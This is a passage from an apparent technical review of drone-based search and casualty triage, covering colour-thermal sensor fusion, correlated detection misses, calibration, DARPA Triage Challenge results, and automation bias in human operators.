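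*Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) covers eleven kinds of vehicle, photographed from 80 to 300 m in all seasons and seven kinds of weather. Five of the eight earlier fusion methods it tested scored below the best thermal-only detector. This may be partly because some of them use older detector designs. With thermal images alone, scores ranged from 18.9 to 52.5 depending on the detector, a far larger difference than adding a second camera made.

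Iaboni and Abichandani (2026), in *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection*, added an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. In the table, their scores are averages over several overlap thresholds, while the others use the usual threshold of 0.5, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Targets | Colour only | Thermal only | Colour and thermal | Fused, at night |
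|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Vehicles | 75.3 | 79.3 | 83.0 | – |
| *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* | Vehicles | 50.7 | 52.5 | 63.1 | 40.0 |
| Iaboni and Abichandani | Vehicles | – | – | 83.4 | 80.0 (three sensors) |
| Li and colleagues | People | – | – | 54.7 | – |

In *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions*, the best fused detector scored 60.6 in normal light but 40.0 at night and 32.6 in fog. The study gives no single-camera scores for night or fog, so it does not show how much the second camera helped in those conditions.

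The score of 80.0 comes from a detector that Iaboni and Abichandani trained on both day and night images. It scored 70.5 at night when they trained it only on day images, and 84.5 when they trained it only on night images. A thermal camera evidently does not remove the domain shift between day and night. These scores may also be too high, because annotators marked the night vehicles in the thermal images and could have missed cold cars.

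Adding the event camera raised the overall score only from 83.4 to 84.2. Elsewhere in the same paper, what seems to be the same three-sensor detector scored 82.2, so the 0.8 gain could be chance.

For people, the gain from fusion is less certain because the study of people reports no single-camera scores. Its fused detector did worse on people who appeared smaller in the image, with size measured as the square root of the area of the box around a person. It scored 58.9 for people between 12 and 20 pixels, 46.0 between 8 and 12, and 26.4 below 8. Below 8 pixels, a simpler detector that just stacked the two images scored slightly higher, at 29.1. By the same measure, the adult lying down is about 17 pixels from 60 m and 8 from 120 m.

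The heron survey comes closest to what a search team needs because it counts misses. Using colour images alone, the detector missed 7% of the nests and birds, and 8% of its detections were false. Early fusion lowered the misses to 4% but raised the false detections to 9%. Late fusion missed the fewest and produced the most false detections. These figures apply only to the image pairs that the researchers could align.

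### Misses that sensors share

Suppose two sensors each miss 20% of people. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If the errors have a correlation ρ, then

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that each sensor misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both sensors miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second sensor then finds 8 of the 20 people in every hundred whom the first missed, instead of 16.

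| Correlation of errors | Both find the person | Only one does | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The middle column contains the failures that a second sensor can expose, because one sensor detects those people and the other misses them. When both sensors miss someone, their matching results look like confirmation that the ground is empty. As the correlation rises, the results differ less often, so the operator may trust the system more even as the second sensor becomes less useful.

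Showing every detection from either sensor keeps the share of people missed at the figure in the last column, but also shows both sensors' false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree removes many false alarms but raises the share of people missed to 36% if the sensors' errors are independent, or 28% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Many causes of failure affect several sensors at once. Greater distance leaves fewer pixels on a person in both the colour and thermal images, and weakens sound and radar echoes. Leaves and rubble block both light and heat. Vibration blurs the images from both cameras if they share a mount, and it also disturbs radar measurements of breathing. Rain streaks the colour image, weakens the thermal signal and adds noise to the microphones. If the software detectors for both cameras were trained on images of people standing in the open, both may miss someone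 curled up under a bush.

A small group of well-hidden people can make the cameras' misses highly correlated. Suppose one person in ten lies under cover that neither camera can see through, and each camera independently misses 11% of the others. Each camera then misses about 20% of people overall, and both miss the same 11% or so. Adding a third camera with the same weakness would lower this only to about 10%, whereas three sensors that each missed 20% independently would all miss the same person only 0.8% of the time.

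When people are under cover, a new viewing angle can help more than a new sensor. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study that combined thermal images from many positions before searching them for hidden people. It reached 96% precision and 93% recall.

Averages over day and night can also exaggerate how much a second sensor helps. In complete darkness, the colour camera misses everyone, so the pair misses as many people as the thermal camera alone. To measure how strongly the two sensors' misses are correlated, testers would have to record which people each sensor missed in each condition. Separate mean average precision (mAP) scores for colour, thermal and fused images don't include this information.

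### What confidence scores leave out

Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.9. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of them contain a person. If only 60 do, the detector is overconfident by 0.3.

Domain shift can cause such a gap without lowering the scores, because the detector calculates them from patterns it learned in training. A warm boulder that resembles a training example of a person can score 0.9. In the earlier test, confidence also changed when the same people were pasted onto different thermal backgrounds.

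Calibration can also fail when people are rarer in a search than in the test frames. Suppose each of 1,000 test frames contains a person, and a detector gives scores near 0.9 to 90 correct boxes and 10 false ones. In a search where one frame in 100 contains a person, the same detector would produce about one correct box and 10 false ones per 1,000 frames. The scores would still be near 0.9, but only about 8% of the boxes would be correct.

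Temperature scaling, a common correction, makes all the scores less extreme by an amount that engineers choose using labelled images. One setting lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75. If the labelled images show a sunny hillside, the correction may be wrong for the same hillside at night.

Even perfect calibration doesn't show how many people a detector missed, because the detector gives scores only to the places it marks. Suppose there are 100 people and the detector marks ten places, each with a score of 0.9. If nine of the marks are correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated, although it has missed 91 people.

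### Can software warn of a miss?

Some warning methods work only if the software detects something. One runs several copies of a detector, trained from different starting points, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. If one copy marks a faint person and the others do not, the operator can check. If all the copies miss the person, they agree and the operator gets no warning, as happens when two sensors share a weakness.

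Other methods score the whole frame, so they can give a warning even when the detector finds nothing. One compares the frame's learned features with those of the training images and flags the frame if it is far from all of them. Another trains a network to compress and rebuild ordinary frames, then flags any frame the network rebuilds badly. Simpler software measures brightness, sharpness or noise directly. *AegisBench* suggested a warning of this kind, based on light level.

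These methods can detect a cause of misses, such as darkness or an unfamiliar landscape, but they can't establish that a particular person is there. Someone lying under a tree in a bright, sharp and familiar scene triggers no warning. From 60 m, an adult lying down covers about 280 of the 327,680 pixels in a thermal frame, less than 0.1%, so losing all of them hardly changes an average over the frame. Scoring each part of the frame separately can reveal a dark yard beside a lit street, but not a person in the yard.

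False warnings limit the sensitivity of these methods too. If engineers set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary frames trigger a warning, a system that searches two frames per second produces six false warnings a minute. Combining successive frames would reduce these warnings but could hide a brief failure.

A quality score that helps a detector may be useless for warning an operator that images have got worse. In the artificial fog test, the score that Feng et al. used to weight the colour image fell only from 0.441 to 0.434 between the lightest and thickest fog. When they altered the brightness instead, the score rose from 0.459 to 0.484 while the detector's average precision fell from 67.8 to 66.4. The score is a setting inside the detector, and Feng et al. don't claim that it measures how good an image looks. An operator who used it to judge the fog would be misled.

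A more direct check is to paste a picture of a person into the live video and see whether the detector finds it. This could reveal that the detector fails against the current background, even if it is reporting nothing. But the pasted person has to look as faint and blurred as a real one would. The detector may easily find a sharp figure pasted into a foggy frame and still miss everyone on the ground.

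### Combining incomplete evidence

A Bayesian network uses related facts to estimate facts that no sensor observed. Each fact is a node, such as "amputation" or "severe bleeding", and arrows connect causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. When a sensor reports, the software updates the probabilities of the other nodes. If no report arrives for a node, the software can leave its value unset.

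*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian network for deciding which casualties need help first. Suitable training data did not exist, so three emergency-medicine experts described how injuries and signs are related. The team assigned strong links probabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 and moderate ones 0.4 to 0.6.

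A simplified example shows the calculation. Suppose 10% of casualties have lost a limb, and severe bleeding affects 90% of them and 20% of the others. Before any report, the probability of severe bleeding is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

If the camera reports an amputation and the network accepts the report as certain, the probability rises to 0.9. But suppose the camera recognises 80% of amputations and wrongly reports one in 10% of other casualties. The probability that a reported amputation is real is then

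(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

and the probability of severe bleeding is about 0.53. The 2025 network accepted each report as certain, because the programs that supplied the reports gave no confidence values. A wrong report could therefore have too much influence. Two reports from the same blurred image are also not independent, and a network that treats them as independent will become too confident.

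The team tested the network in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition with simulated mass-casualty scenes. Two drones with colour and thermal cameras looked for casualties and bleeding, and three walking robots examined people more closely. Human volunteers and medical mannequins played the 20 casualties, and the system could report nine signs for each. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) analyse the same field data in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, so their paper is not a second trial.

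| | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 75 |
| No answer | 125 | 9 |
| Share of answers that were correct | 46% | 56% |

The network greatly increased the number of correct answers but also more than doubled the number of wrong ones. Before, a medic could tell from a gap in the report that nobody had checked that sign. The network filled nearly every gap with an inferred answer, and 44% of all answers were then wrong. A medic would need to know which answers came from a sensor and which were inferred.

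The system gave some answers without any direct observation. Without the network, it never reported whether a casualty had a head injury; with the network, it gave 19 answers, 15 of them correct. A program that always gave the most common answer might have done as well. The 2026 paper compares the network with random guessing, which is easier to beat.

The nine missing answers were all about one casualty whom the robots never found. The network could infer an unseen injury once a robot had found someone, but it could not infer that another person was there.

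*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) combines drone video with data from a chest-worn sensor. Its non-Bayesian neural network classified six behaviours, including limping, crawling and collapsing, with 85.7% accuracy. Healthy cadets acted out the behaviours, and the researchers used hospital data to alter the heart and breathing rates for three of the behaviours. The altered signals may make those three easier to distinguish than they would be in real casualties. The sensor could provide evidence when trees hide the wearer from the drone, but most missing hikers and earthquake victims don't wear one.

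### Describing the scene in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in sentences. It divides the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses those numbers and the question to produce an answer word by word. An operator could ask it what the frame shows or whether the frame is clear enough to judge, which isn't possible with a detector that only draws boxes.

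People who appear small in an image can be lost when the image is shrunk to fit the model's input size. One widely used design takes images 336 pixels wide and divides them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A thermal frame 640 pixels wide shrinks to about half its width, and the adult lying down, seen from 60 m, then measures about 16 by 5 pixels, little more than the width of one patch among several hundred. As with detectors, dividing the image into tiles keeps more detail but needs more computation.

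The model also learns which things usually occur together, so it may mention a swimmer who isn't there when given a dark picture of a capsized the boat. This false alarm is harder to check than a detector's box, because the description may not include the swimmer's position in the frame. The opposite error, a silent failure, can occur when the model describes a black frame as "No people are visible." The description is true, but an operator may take it to mean that the ground is empty.

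To measure both kinds of error, testers need clear images with people, clear images without people, and images too poor to judge. Suppose a model mentions a person in 5 of 100 clear, empty images, and answers "no people" for 80 of 100 unreadable ones when it should answer that it can't tell. A test with only clear images would miss the second, more frequent error. The test images must also be dark, thermal or aerial, like those of the search.

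Language can also describe the conditions in which an image was taken, rather than what it shows. In *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions*, each pair of training images has labels for altitude, camera angle, time, weather, light and type of place. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, turns these labels into numbers, from which the detector learns how much to rely on each camera. When the researchers had the detector learn this from the images alone, its score fell from 63.1 to 60.5 mAP. In flight, the detector infers the conditions from the images, without labels. It uses them only to weight the cameras, so it doesn't warn the operator when conditions are poor.

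## How have whole systems performed in field trials at night?

Most tests of drone sensors examine one part at a time, such as a detector or a microphone array. In a field trial, the aircraft must also reach the right place, keep its radio link and report a position before time runs out, and a failure at any of these steps can mean that a person is not found. The DARPA Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026, included such trials in the dark. Teams sent drones and ground robots into staged disasters to find casualties, played by actors and manikins, and then assess their injuries from a distance. The Bayesian network that filled gaps in casualty reports came from this competition.

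### An earlier contest underground

DARPA had already run the Subterranean Challenge, in which robots searched mines, an unfinished nuclear power station and other underground spaces. Its second round ran from 18 to 27 February 2020 at the power station, in Washington State, according to The Robot Report. breakingnews.fr's *Des robots prennent le contrôle d'une centrale nucléaire pour le défi souterrain* lists some of the hidden objects: a red backpack, a phone sending video over Wi-Fi, an air vent, a manikin that played a recorded voice, and a pipe leaking carbon dioxide. Robots could find the backpack with a camera, but they needed a gas sensor to detect the leak and a microphone to detect the voice. Some objects lay on high ledges where only a drone could see them.

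When a robot from the Australian team CSIRO Data61 detected carbon dioxide, a human operator hundreds of metres away entered the coordinates and won the team a point. The organisers limited the number of reports each team could send, so the operator had to judge whether a detection was worth reporting.

Getting to the objects was also difficult. Teams relied on chains of radio relays, some of which the robots dropped along the way, but still lost contact at times. At the final in September 2021, a four-legged robot from the winning team, Cerberus, stopped in a tunnel with a long, smooth, featureless wall. Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare* reports that it stood there until it found an opening into another passage.

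### The 2025 courses and their points

The second event of the Triage Challenge took place in September and October 2025 at Guardian Centers, a training site in Perry, Georgia. One course simulated a C-130 transport plane crash and the other an ambush at night. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, conditions ranged from lit areas to complete darkness and from wet to dusty. The organisers could also add fog, smoke, flashing lights, hot spots, voices, and the sounds of gunfire and explosions. Some casualties were partly hidden, lay in groups with overlapping limbs, or were mixed in with live responders. Others could be completely hidden under a shallow layer of rubble, which would give an advantage to a sensor that can penetrate it.

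Each run lasted less than 30 minutes. For every casualty, a team could earn the following points.

| Item reported | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +5 | 0 |
| Location in the first 5, 10 or 15 minutes | +3, +2 or +1 extra | – |
| Severe bleeding | +4 | −2 |
| Respiratory distress | +4 | −2 |
| Heart rate and breathing rate | +1 each | 0 |
| Injuries to head, torso, arms and legs | +1 each | −1 each |
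| Alertness (eyes, speech, movement) | +2 each | −2 each |
| Early answers on bleeding, breathing and vital signs | up to +5 extra | 0 |

Finding someone was worth at most 8 points, while the medical answers were worth up to 25. Teams could earn more by noticing later changes in a casualty's condition. A system that found 20 people after the first 15 minutes and gave no medical answers would earn 100 points, while one that found only five people, but found them immediately and answered every medical question correctly, would earn 165.

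Finding one more person could lower a team's score, because a system that located someone late and got every medical answer wrong would gain 5 points and lose 14. Guessing about severe bleeding raised a team's score on average if it was right more than a third of the time, since a correct answer added twice as many points as a wrong one took away. The results are also a poor measure of false alarms, because the scoring table lists no deduction for reporting a casualty where there was none.

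### Did the systems do worse at night?

DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores for each course. The table ranks the teams by their results at night.

| Team | Night ambush | C-130 crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| Chiron | 181 | 176 | 357 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
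| AIR TAGS | 110 | 33 | 143 |
| Robotika | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DART, the team of the research organisation Battelle, won on total points but came fourth at night, when it scored little more than a third of what it had scored on the crash course. UAS-DTU scored more than twice as much at night as on the crash course. Of the seven teams that scored on both courses, four did better at night. The night course gives little support for the claim that Battelle's technology outperformed its rivals in the dark, although the company's press release about the victory calls the technology faster, smarter and more capable in complex scenarios (Battelle, 2025).

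These figures don't show how much darkness itself mattered. The two courses also differed in terrain and in the scenes they represented, and the tables don't list the number of casualties on either. Each team's total came from just one scored run per course, so a team could have lost most of its points to a crashed drone or a broken radio link. At the first event, in 2024, a single team's scores varied widely between runs. Chiron scored 71, 53 and 28 in its three runs, and Engineering Dynamics scored 62 in one and nothing in the other two.

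The scores also can't be converted into recall, because they mix finding people with assessing them. In 2025, for example, RoboScout won a prize for finding the most casualties, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, but it finished 98 points behind DART.

### How one team searched by day and by night

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the University of Pennsylvania's team, PRONTO, built for the first two events. The drone carried a colour camera for daytime and a thermal camera for night, each with its own YOLOv8 detector. The team further trained the daytime detector on images from its own flights, and the night detector on both public thermal images and its own. The software reduced the thermal camera's 14-bit images to 8 bits,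 then increased the contrast within each part of the image. It did this both in training and in flight, so that the detector always received the same kind of image.

When the detector marked a person, the software drew an imaginary line from the camera through the centre of the box and calculated where it met the ground. This calculation depends on the drone's measured position and tilt. From a height of 60 m, an error of 2° in the tilt moves a point directly below the drone by about 2.1 m. The method also assumes that the person is at ground level. For someone higher up,

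position error = height above the ground × tan(viewing angle from vertical)

A person on a 3 m roof, seen at 45°, would therefore appear 3 m too far away.

The drone passed over the same people several times, so the software had to group sightings of each person. It counted a new sighting within 2 m of a known casualty as the same person, and otherwise recorded a new casualty. It averaged the positions from each casualty's sightings, giving more weight to sightings near the centre of the image, where the calculated position is more accurate.

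This 2 m rule prevents one person from appearing on the map repeatedly, but it can also hide people. Two casualties lying 1 m apart would usually become a single marker, even if the detector had drawn a correct box around each. The 2025 courses included such groups. Someone who walked more than 2 m between sightings could be marked as two casualties. A ground robot might not correct the count, because it used the same rule to match the people it found with those on the drone's map.

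The team's wheeled ground robots then drove to the marked positions. Their colour cameras combined several pictures taken at different exposures so they could work at night without a lamp. A stopped robot can use longer exposures than a moving drone, though a casualty's movements still blur the picture. A laser scanner measured the distance to the person, and other sensors measured breathing and heartbeat.

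### What the Pennsylvania team measured

Hughes and colleagues tested their injury software on their own collection of labelled images. The best of three methods was right about head injuries in 83.5% of cases, about whether the eyes were open in 80.6%, and about torso injuries in 74.6%. For arms and legs, the best figures were 68.7% and 64.2%. For severe bleeding, the best method was right in only 50.5% of cases, which is about the same as chance. Under the 2025 scoring rules, a system with that accuracy would still have gained about one point per casualty on average.

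The paper gives no corresponding figure for finding people, by day or by night, so it shows how a drone can map casualties in the dark but not how many it misses.

In the first year, the team used a neural network to estimate heart rate from video. Its estimates looked reasonable, so an operator could easily have overlooked the failure, but further analysis suggested that they tended to fall between 72 and 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate. At night the network could not get the ten seconds of usable video it needed, so the team switched to radar. The radar worked when people sat still, but their movements could mask the heartbeat. The robot therefore used a loudspeaker to ask people to keep still, which helps only if they can hear and obey.

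The team measured breathing with a thermal camera that tracked temperature changes around the nostrils. When breath and skin differed from the surrounding air by at least 5 °F (about 3 °C), the measurements agreed with a chest-worn sensor about 90% of the time. The method needed a clear view of the face and would fail on a night when the air was close to body temperature.

Training data limited the search software too. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the RoboScout team, says that a robot will miss casualties who are half-buried in rubble, hidden by leaves or missing a limb if its training images did not include such cases. The competition could expose this weakness, but a score that combines location, bleeding and heart rate would not show which kinds of casualties the robots had missed.

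### A separate test of finding people

For the finals, held from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site near College Station in Texas, DARPA tested some skills separately. One 15-minute test was only about finding casualties. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) give the formula, which amounts to

score = 100 × average over the run of (people found so far − 0.5 × false reports so far) / people present

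with negative results counted as zero. The software updated the two counts every five seconds.

Suppose there are 20 casualties. A system that finds only ten, all at the start, scores 50. A system that finds all 20 at the halfway point also scores 50, so the same score can mean a recall of 50% or 100%. Ten false reports at the start would lower either score by 25 points. But the score can never exceed the percentage of casualties found, so it gives a minimum for recall, which the 2025 scores did not.

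The rules discouraged guessing in other ways. DARPA capped the number of casualties a team could report and did not reveal the cap in advance. Teams could not withdraw a report, and each report needed a picture. The reported position had to match the casualty's zone, which had a radius of at least 2 m, and had to be on the correct floor of a building. Unlike the operator in the Subterranean Challenge, people could not mark casualties on images or choose which detections to submit.

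DARPA lists DART as the winner of this test. To receive the prize, a team had to find at least 60% of the casualties and navigate autonomously at least 60% of the time. DART must have met both minimums if DARPA enforced them. The list of winners doesn't give the share of casualties DART found or separate results by lighting conditions, so the 60% minimum can't be taken as its recall at night.

### Working with medics

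The grand prize depended on a different test, in which robots helped medics search for and treat casualties. The robots started ten minutes before the medics. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal on a summer morning in which the robots also went first. RoboScout's two drones and three robot dogs searched a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen victims. They mapped people's positions and assessed their injuries, and two medics studied the results on tablets before going in.

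DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* lists casualties indoors, poor light, smoke and fire among the difficulties of the final test. On night courses, teams could not light the scene with visible lamps, so their robots had to rely on thermal cameras, very sensitive colour cameras or other sensors that work without visible light. The drones carried small lights only so that safety staff could tell them apart.

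The score again combined several measures: how quickly teams found casualties (25%), how quickly they made a first assessment (25%), the share of severely injured people whom the medics treated in time (20%), and decisions about evacuation (30%). In the semi-final, each team had two runs by day and two by night, and DARPA counted the better run of each pair. A team could therefore fail badly on one night run and still reach the last round.

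RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, won the $1.5 million grand prize, and DART came second. Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying that some teams did well at finding victims and others at triage or evacuation. The separate prizes fit this description, since DART won those for finding people, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout won only the one for vital signs. RoboScout's overall win is good evidence that its robots and medics worked well together, but not that it had the best sensors for finding people.

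### Did the robots double the number of people found?

According to Infobae, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty DARPA had placed, while medics without robots found about half. UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej* gives the same comparison. Both articles rely on a report by the technology site Ars Technica, so they count as one source for this result.

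Minor counting errors are unlikely to explain a difference that large. But it measures the benefit of a whole team of machines, in which drones covered the open ground and robot dogs searched buildings, basements and vehicles. One scenario, a tornado at an open-air market, had 54 casualties in buildings, basements and cars, so the robot dogs may have found many of the people the unaided medics missed. DARPA's rules also made indoor flight difficult. Drones over 300 g needed propeller guards to enter a building, and any drone that landed on the course could not take off again in that run.

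Time may also account for part of the difference. The semi-final runs lasted 25 minutes and the medics entered after ten, which left them 15. If the two unaided medics had the same 15 minutes and split those 54 casualties between them, each had about 33 seconds per casualty, including walking and treatment. They might have missed people because they never got to them. A fairer test of the sensors would give extra searchers on foot the same ten-minute head start as the robots.

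The results also do not separate the people found by robots from those found by medics. Teams could let medics add information to the shared map, so the result for "RoboScout and its medics" may include people whom a medic found without a robot's help. Neither summary gives the number of false reports or the number of times the medics searched without robots.

The main gap for night searches is that the comparison doesn't separate results in darkness from results in daylight. UA.News says the tornado scenario took place by day and an attack on a military base by night, so the count of 54 casualties comes from a daytime scene. Finding everyone at the military base would be much stronger evidence about searching in the dark, but it would still need separate counts for the drones, the robot dogs and the medics.

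### How much did people steer the robots?

Both news sites report that RoboScout's operators controlled robots by hand for nearly 40% of each run. Under the scoring rules, a team received 15 bonus points if its machines worked autonomously for at least 60% of a run, and there was no penalty for manual control within the other 40%. RoboScout's operators may have steered that much because the robots needed help, or because doing so gave the team a small advantage without a penalty.

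DARPA counted manual control whenever an operator entered a marked zone around the controls, so the figure includes moments when nobody was steering. It also covers only navigation. Software had to recognise the casualties and assess their injuries without human help, even while a person was steering. But steering affects what the robot's sensors pick up, so a robot may find someone in a cellar because an operator turned it towards the open door.

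The finals were realistic in some ways that affect what a thermal camera detects. Infobae reports that the organisers warmed the artificial blood so that it cooled on the ground much like real blood, and that about 500 trained volunteers played the wounded. Living actors also give off heat and breathe, unlike ordinary manikins. But Jeremy Pamplin, who ran the programme, told Ars Technica that the teams' models still need testing on data from real trauma patients, because the teams had trained them mainly in simulations, as UA.News reports.

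### Real searches

Teams in a competition know that there are casualties inside a marked boundary. A rescue team looking for a hiker may fly for hours without knowing whether anyone is in the area it is searching. If it detects nobody, the sensor or the software may have missed the hiker, or the team may be searching the wrong area.

Published accounts of real rescues can't easily fill this gap, because successful searches are more likely to make the news than failed ones. Suppose drone teams carry out 100 night searches and find the missing person in 20. If the press reports all 20 successes but only one in ten of the failures, readers will learn of 20 successes and eight failures, which is an apparent success rate of 71% instead of the true 20%.

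A success may also depend heavily on other information. Finding someone with a thermal camera is far easier if a phone signal has already narrowed the search from a whole mountainside to one field. The rescue shows that the camera could detect that person on that night, but not how many people it would miss in other searches.

Detailed accounts of failure are therefore particularly useful. Manzini and Murphy's analysis of the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker, is a rare example, but even there recall can't be calculated for her, because nobody knows whether she was in any of the images.

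Rescue teams could get closer to such a figure by recording every flight, including unsuccessful ones. When searchers later find someone, they could check whether a drone had already flown over that spot, and if so at what height, in what light and with which sensor. If the person was there during the flight and the drone didn't detect them, it would count as a documented miss.

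## How do operators respond to automated detections that may be wrong?

A detector can help a search only if the person watching its output responds well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated report, or the absence of one, without enough checking. It can lead an operator to send a team to a warm rock that the software has labelled "person", or to stop looking because the software has reported nothing, even though someone is visible in the image.

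Search teams usually discover a false detection when they reach the location and find, for example, a rock instead of a person. If operators assume an area is empty because the detector reported nothing, they may never learn that it missed someone. Researchers have paid less attention to this second kind of error. Of the wildlife studies that Delisle and colleagues reviewed, 34 addressed the risk of mistaking something else for an animal, nearly four times as many as addressed overlooked animals.

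Operators can also rely on a detector too little. After many false alarms, they may dismiss a correct one.

### Following a wrong cue

The experiments closest to a night drone search took place in virtual reality. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, analysed the answers of 17 people who watched the view from a simulated quadcopter at 25 m. As each object came into view, a simulated AI placed a marker over it, red for a target and blue for a non-target. The participants knew that the AI made mistakes. They had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer by pressing a button. For half of the session, the researchers dimmed the scene to simulate night.

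In the dark scene, participants were right 84.5% of the time on average, but only 43.5% of the time when the marker had the wrong colour. The researchers describe no condition without a marker, so some of the wrongly marked objects may have been hard to classify anyway.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When the marker was wrong, even the answers they gave with very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time.

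The researchers also combined the recorded answers into simulated teams, whose members never spoke to each other. When the marker was wrong, a majority vote of eight people was right 42.6% of the time, slightly less often than one person. The wrong colour had pushed everyone towards the same mistake, so their errors were correlated. Giving more weight to confident answers raised the figure to 54.4%.

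*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task to compare an instant marker with a slower, more reliable one.

| | Instant marker | Delayed marker |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| Reliability of the AI | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
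| People's accuracy overall | 79% | 87% |

The last row can be calculated from the other rows if each AI erred as often as its settings specified. People were about as accurate as the AI would have been alone when the marker was instant, and slightly less accurate when it was delayed. With the delayed marker, they also gave wrong or late answers to about one in ten objects that the AI had classified correctly. Having a person make the final decision therefore added almost no accuracy in this task.

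Baker and colleagues attribute the difference between the two conditions to timing, arguing that an instant marker produces "blind compliance" while a delay lets people form their own opinion first. But the delayed AI was also more reliable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of reliability. "Blind compliance" is too strong, since anyone who always followed the marker would have scored zero when it was wrong. The delayed marker would have been wrong for only about 15 of 150 objects, so its results depend on very few cases. The two papers give identical figures for the participants' number, age and sex, so they may not be independent studies.

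### Overlooking what the detector missed

A wrong marker at least shows the operator where to look. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five online experiments that tested what happens when there is no marker. Participants looked at ten letter-like shapes on a cloudy background and decided whether one was a perfect T. In four of the experiments, a simulated detector drew a box around the T, much as a drone's detector draws boxes around people, but sometimes it boxed the wrong shape or left a T unmarked.

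People noticed the detector's false alarms far more often than its misses. Checking a false alarm required examining only the boxed shape, while finding a missed T could require examining all ten shapes. Even a very inaccurate detector made the task easier when it was right, but people were less likely to notice a detector's errors when it was very accurate.

Participants caught more of the detector's misses when the researchers told them that images without a T mattered most and that they should classify these correctly themselves. Telling people which images mattered had little effect on how well they caught false alarms. Each participant saw only about 120 images, so the experiments don't show whether such an instruction still works after hours of drone video.

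Medical researchers have found the same problem with software that marks possible tumours on X-rays. Matzen and colleagues report from this research that correct marks can improve detection, but that viewers are very likely to miss a tumour the software leaves unmarked.

An operator who checks only the boxes drawn by the detector can miss many more people at night, when the detector finds fewer of them. Suppose an operator searching alone would find 70% of the people visible in a video, and the detector finds 80%. If their errors are independent and the operator keeps searching the whole picture, together they find 94%. If the operator checks only the boxes, they find at most 80%. Now suppose the detector finds only 20% as the light fades, while the operator would still find 70% alone. Searching the whole picture would bring the total to 76%, but checking only the boxes would find at most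 20%. The operator may have learned to check only the boxes because the detector worked well by day.

### Too many false alarms

False alarms take time to check. In the earlier test on mountain-search images, a small detector produced roughly 100 false detections a minute at its stricter threshold. If each took two seconds to check, one minute of flight would create more than three minutes of work. Even if software merged repeated detections into ten alerts a minute, checking them would take a third of the operator's time.

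Frequent false alarms can also make people respond worse to correct alerts. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which participants did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. Participants did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. The false alarms slowed them down, and they made more errors even when an alert was correct. They relied less on the aid that often missed things and watched the raw data themselves.

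This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that misses are harder to catch, because the experiments measured different things. Dixon's participants had two tasks, so every false alarm took attention away from the other one. Participants searching for a T had only one task and as much time as they wanted. A drone operator who also flies the aircraft is more like Dixon's participants.

Results on trust also conflict. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that false alarms often reduced trust more than misses did, but that Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found the two had similar effects when both were easy to see. In difficult tasks, people may not notice many of the misses, which then can't affect their trust.

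A false alarm and a miss in the same image may do more harm than the two errors separately. Müller found this in an earlier study of fault detection, in which an AI sometimes highlighted a fault-free area and left the real fault unmarked. The false mark may have drawn attention away from the fault. The same could happen if a drone's detector boxes a rock and misses a person beside it.

Some systems try to reduce the number of alerts by checking doubtful detections first. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), one operator supervises several drones, each with a low and a high confidence threshold. If a detection passes only the low threshold, the drone scans further. It raises a high-confidence alert if the score rises enough and otherwise dismisses the detection. This leaves the operator more time for strong detections. But the drone may dismiss a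 correct detection of a person under a tree if the score stays low, particularly if it scans again through the same branches.

### When targets are rare

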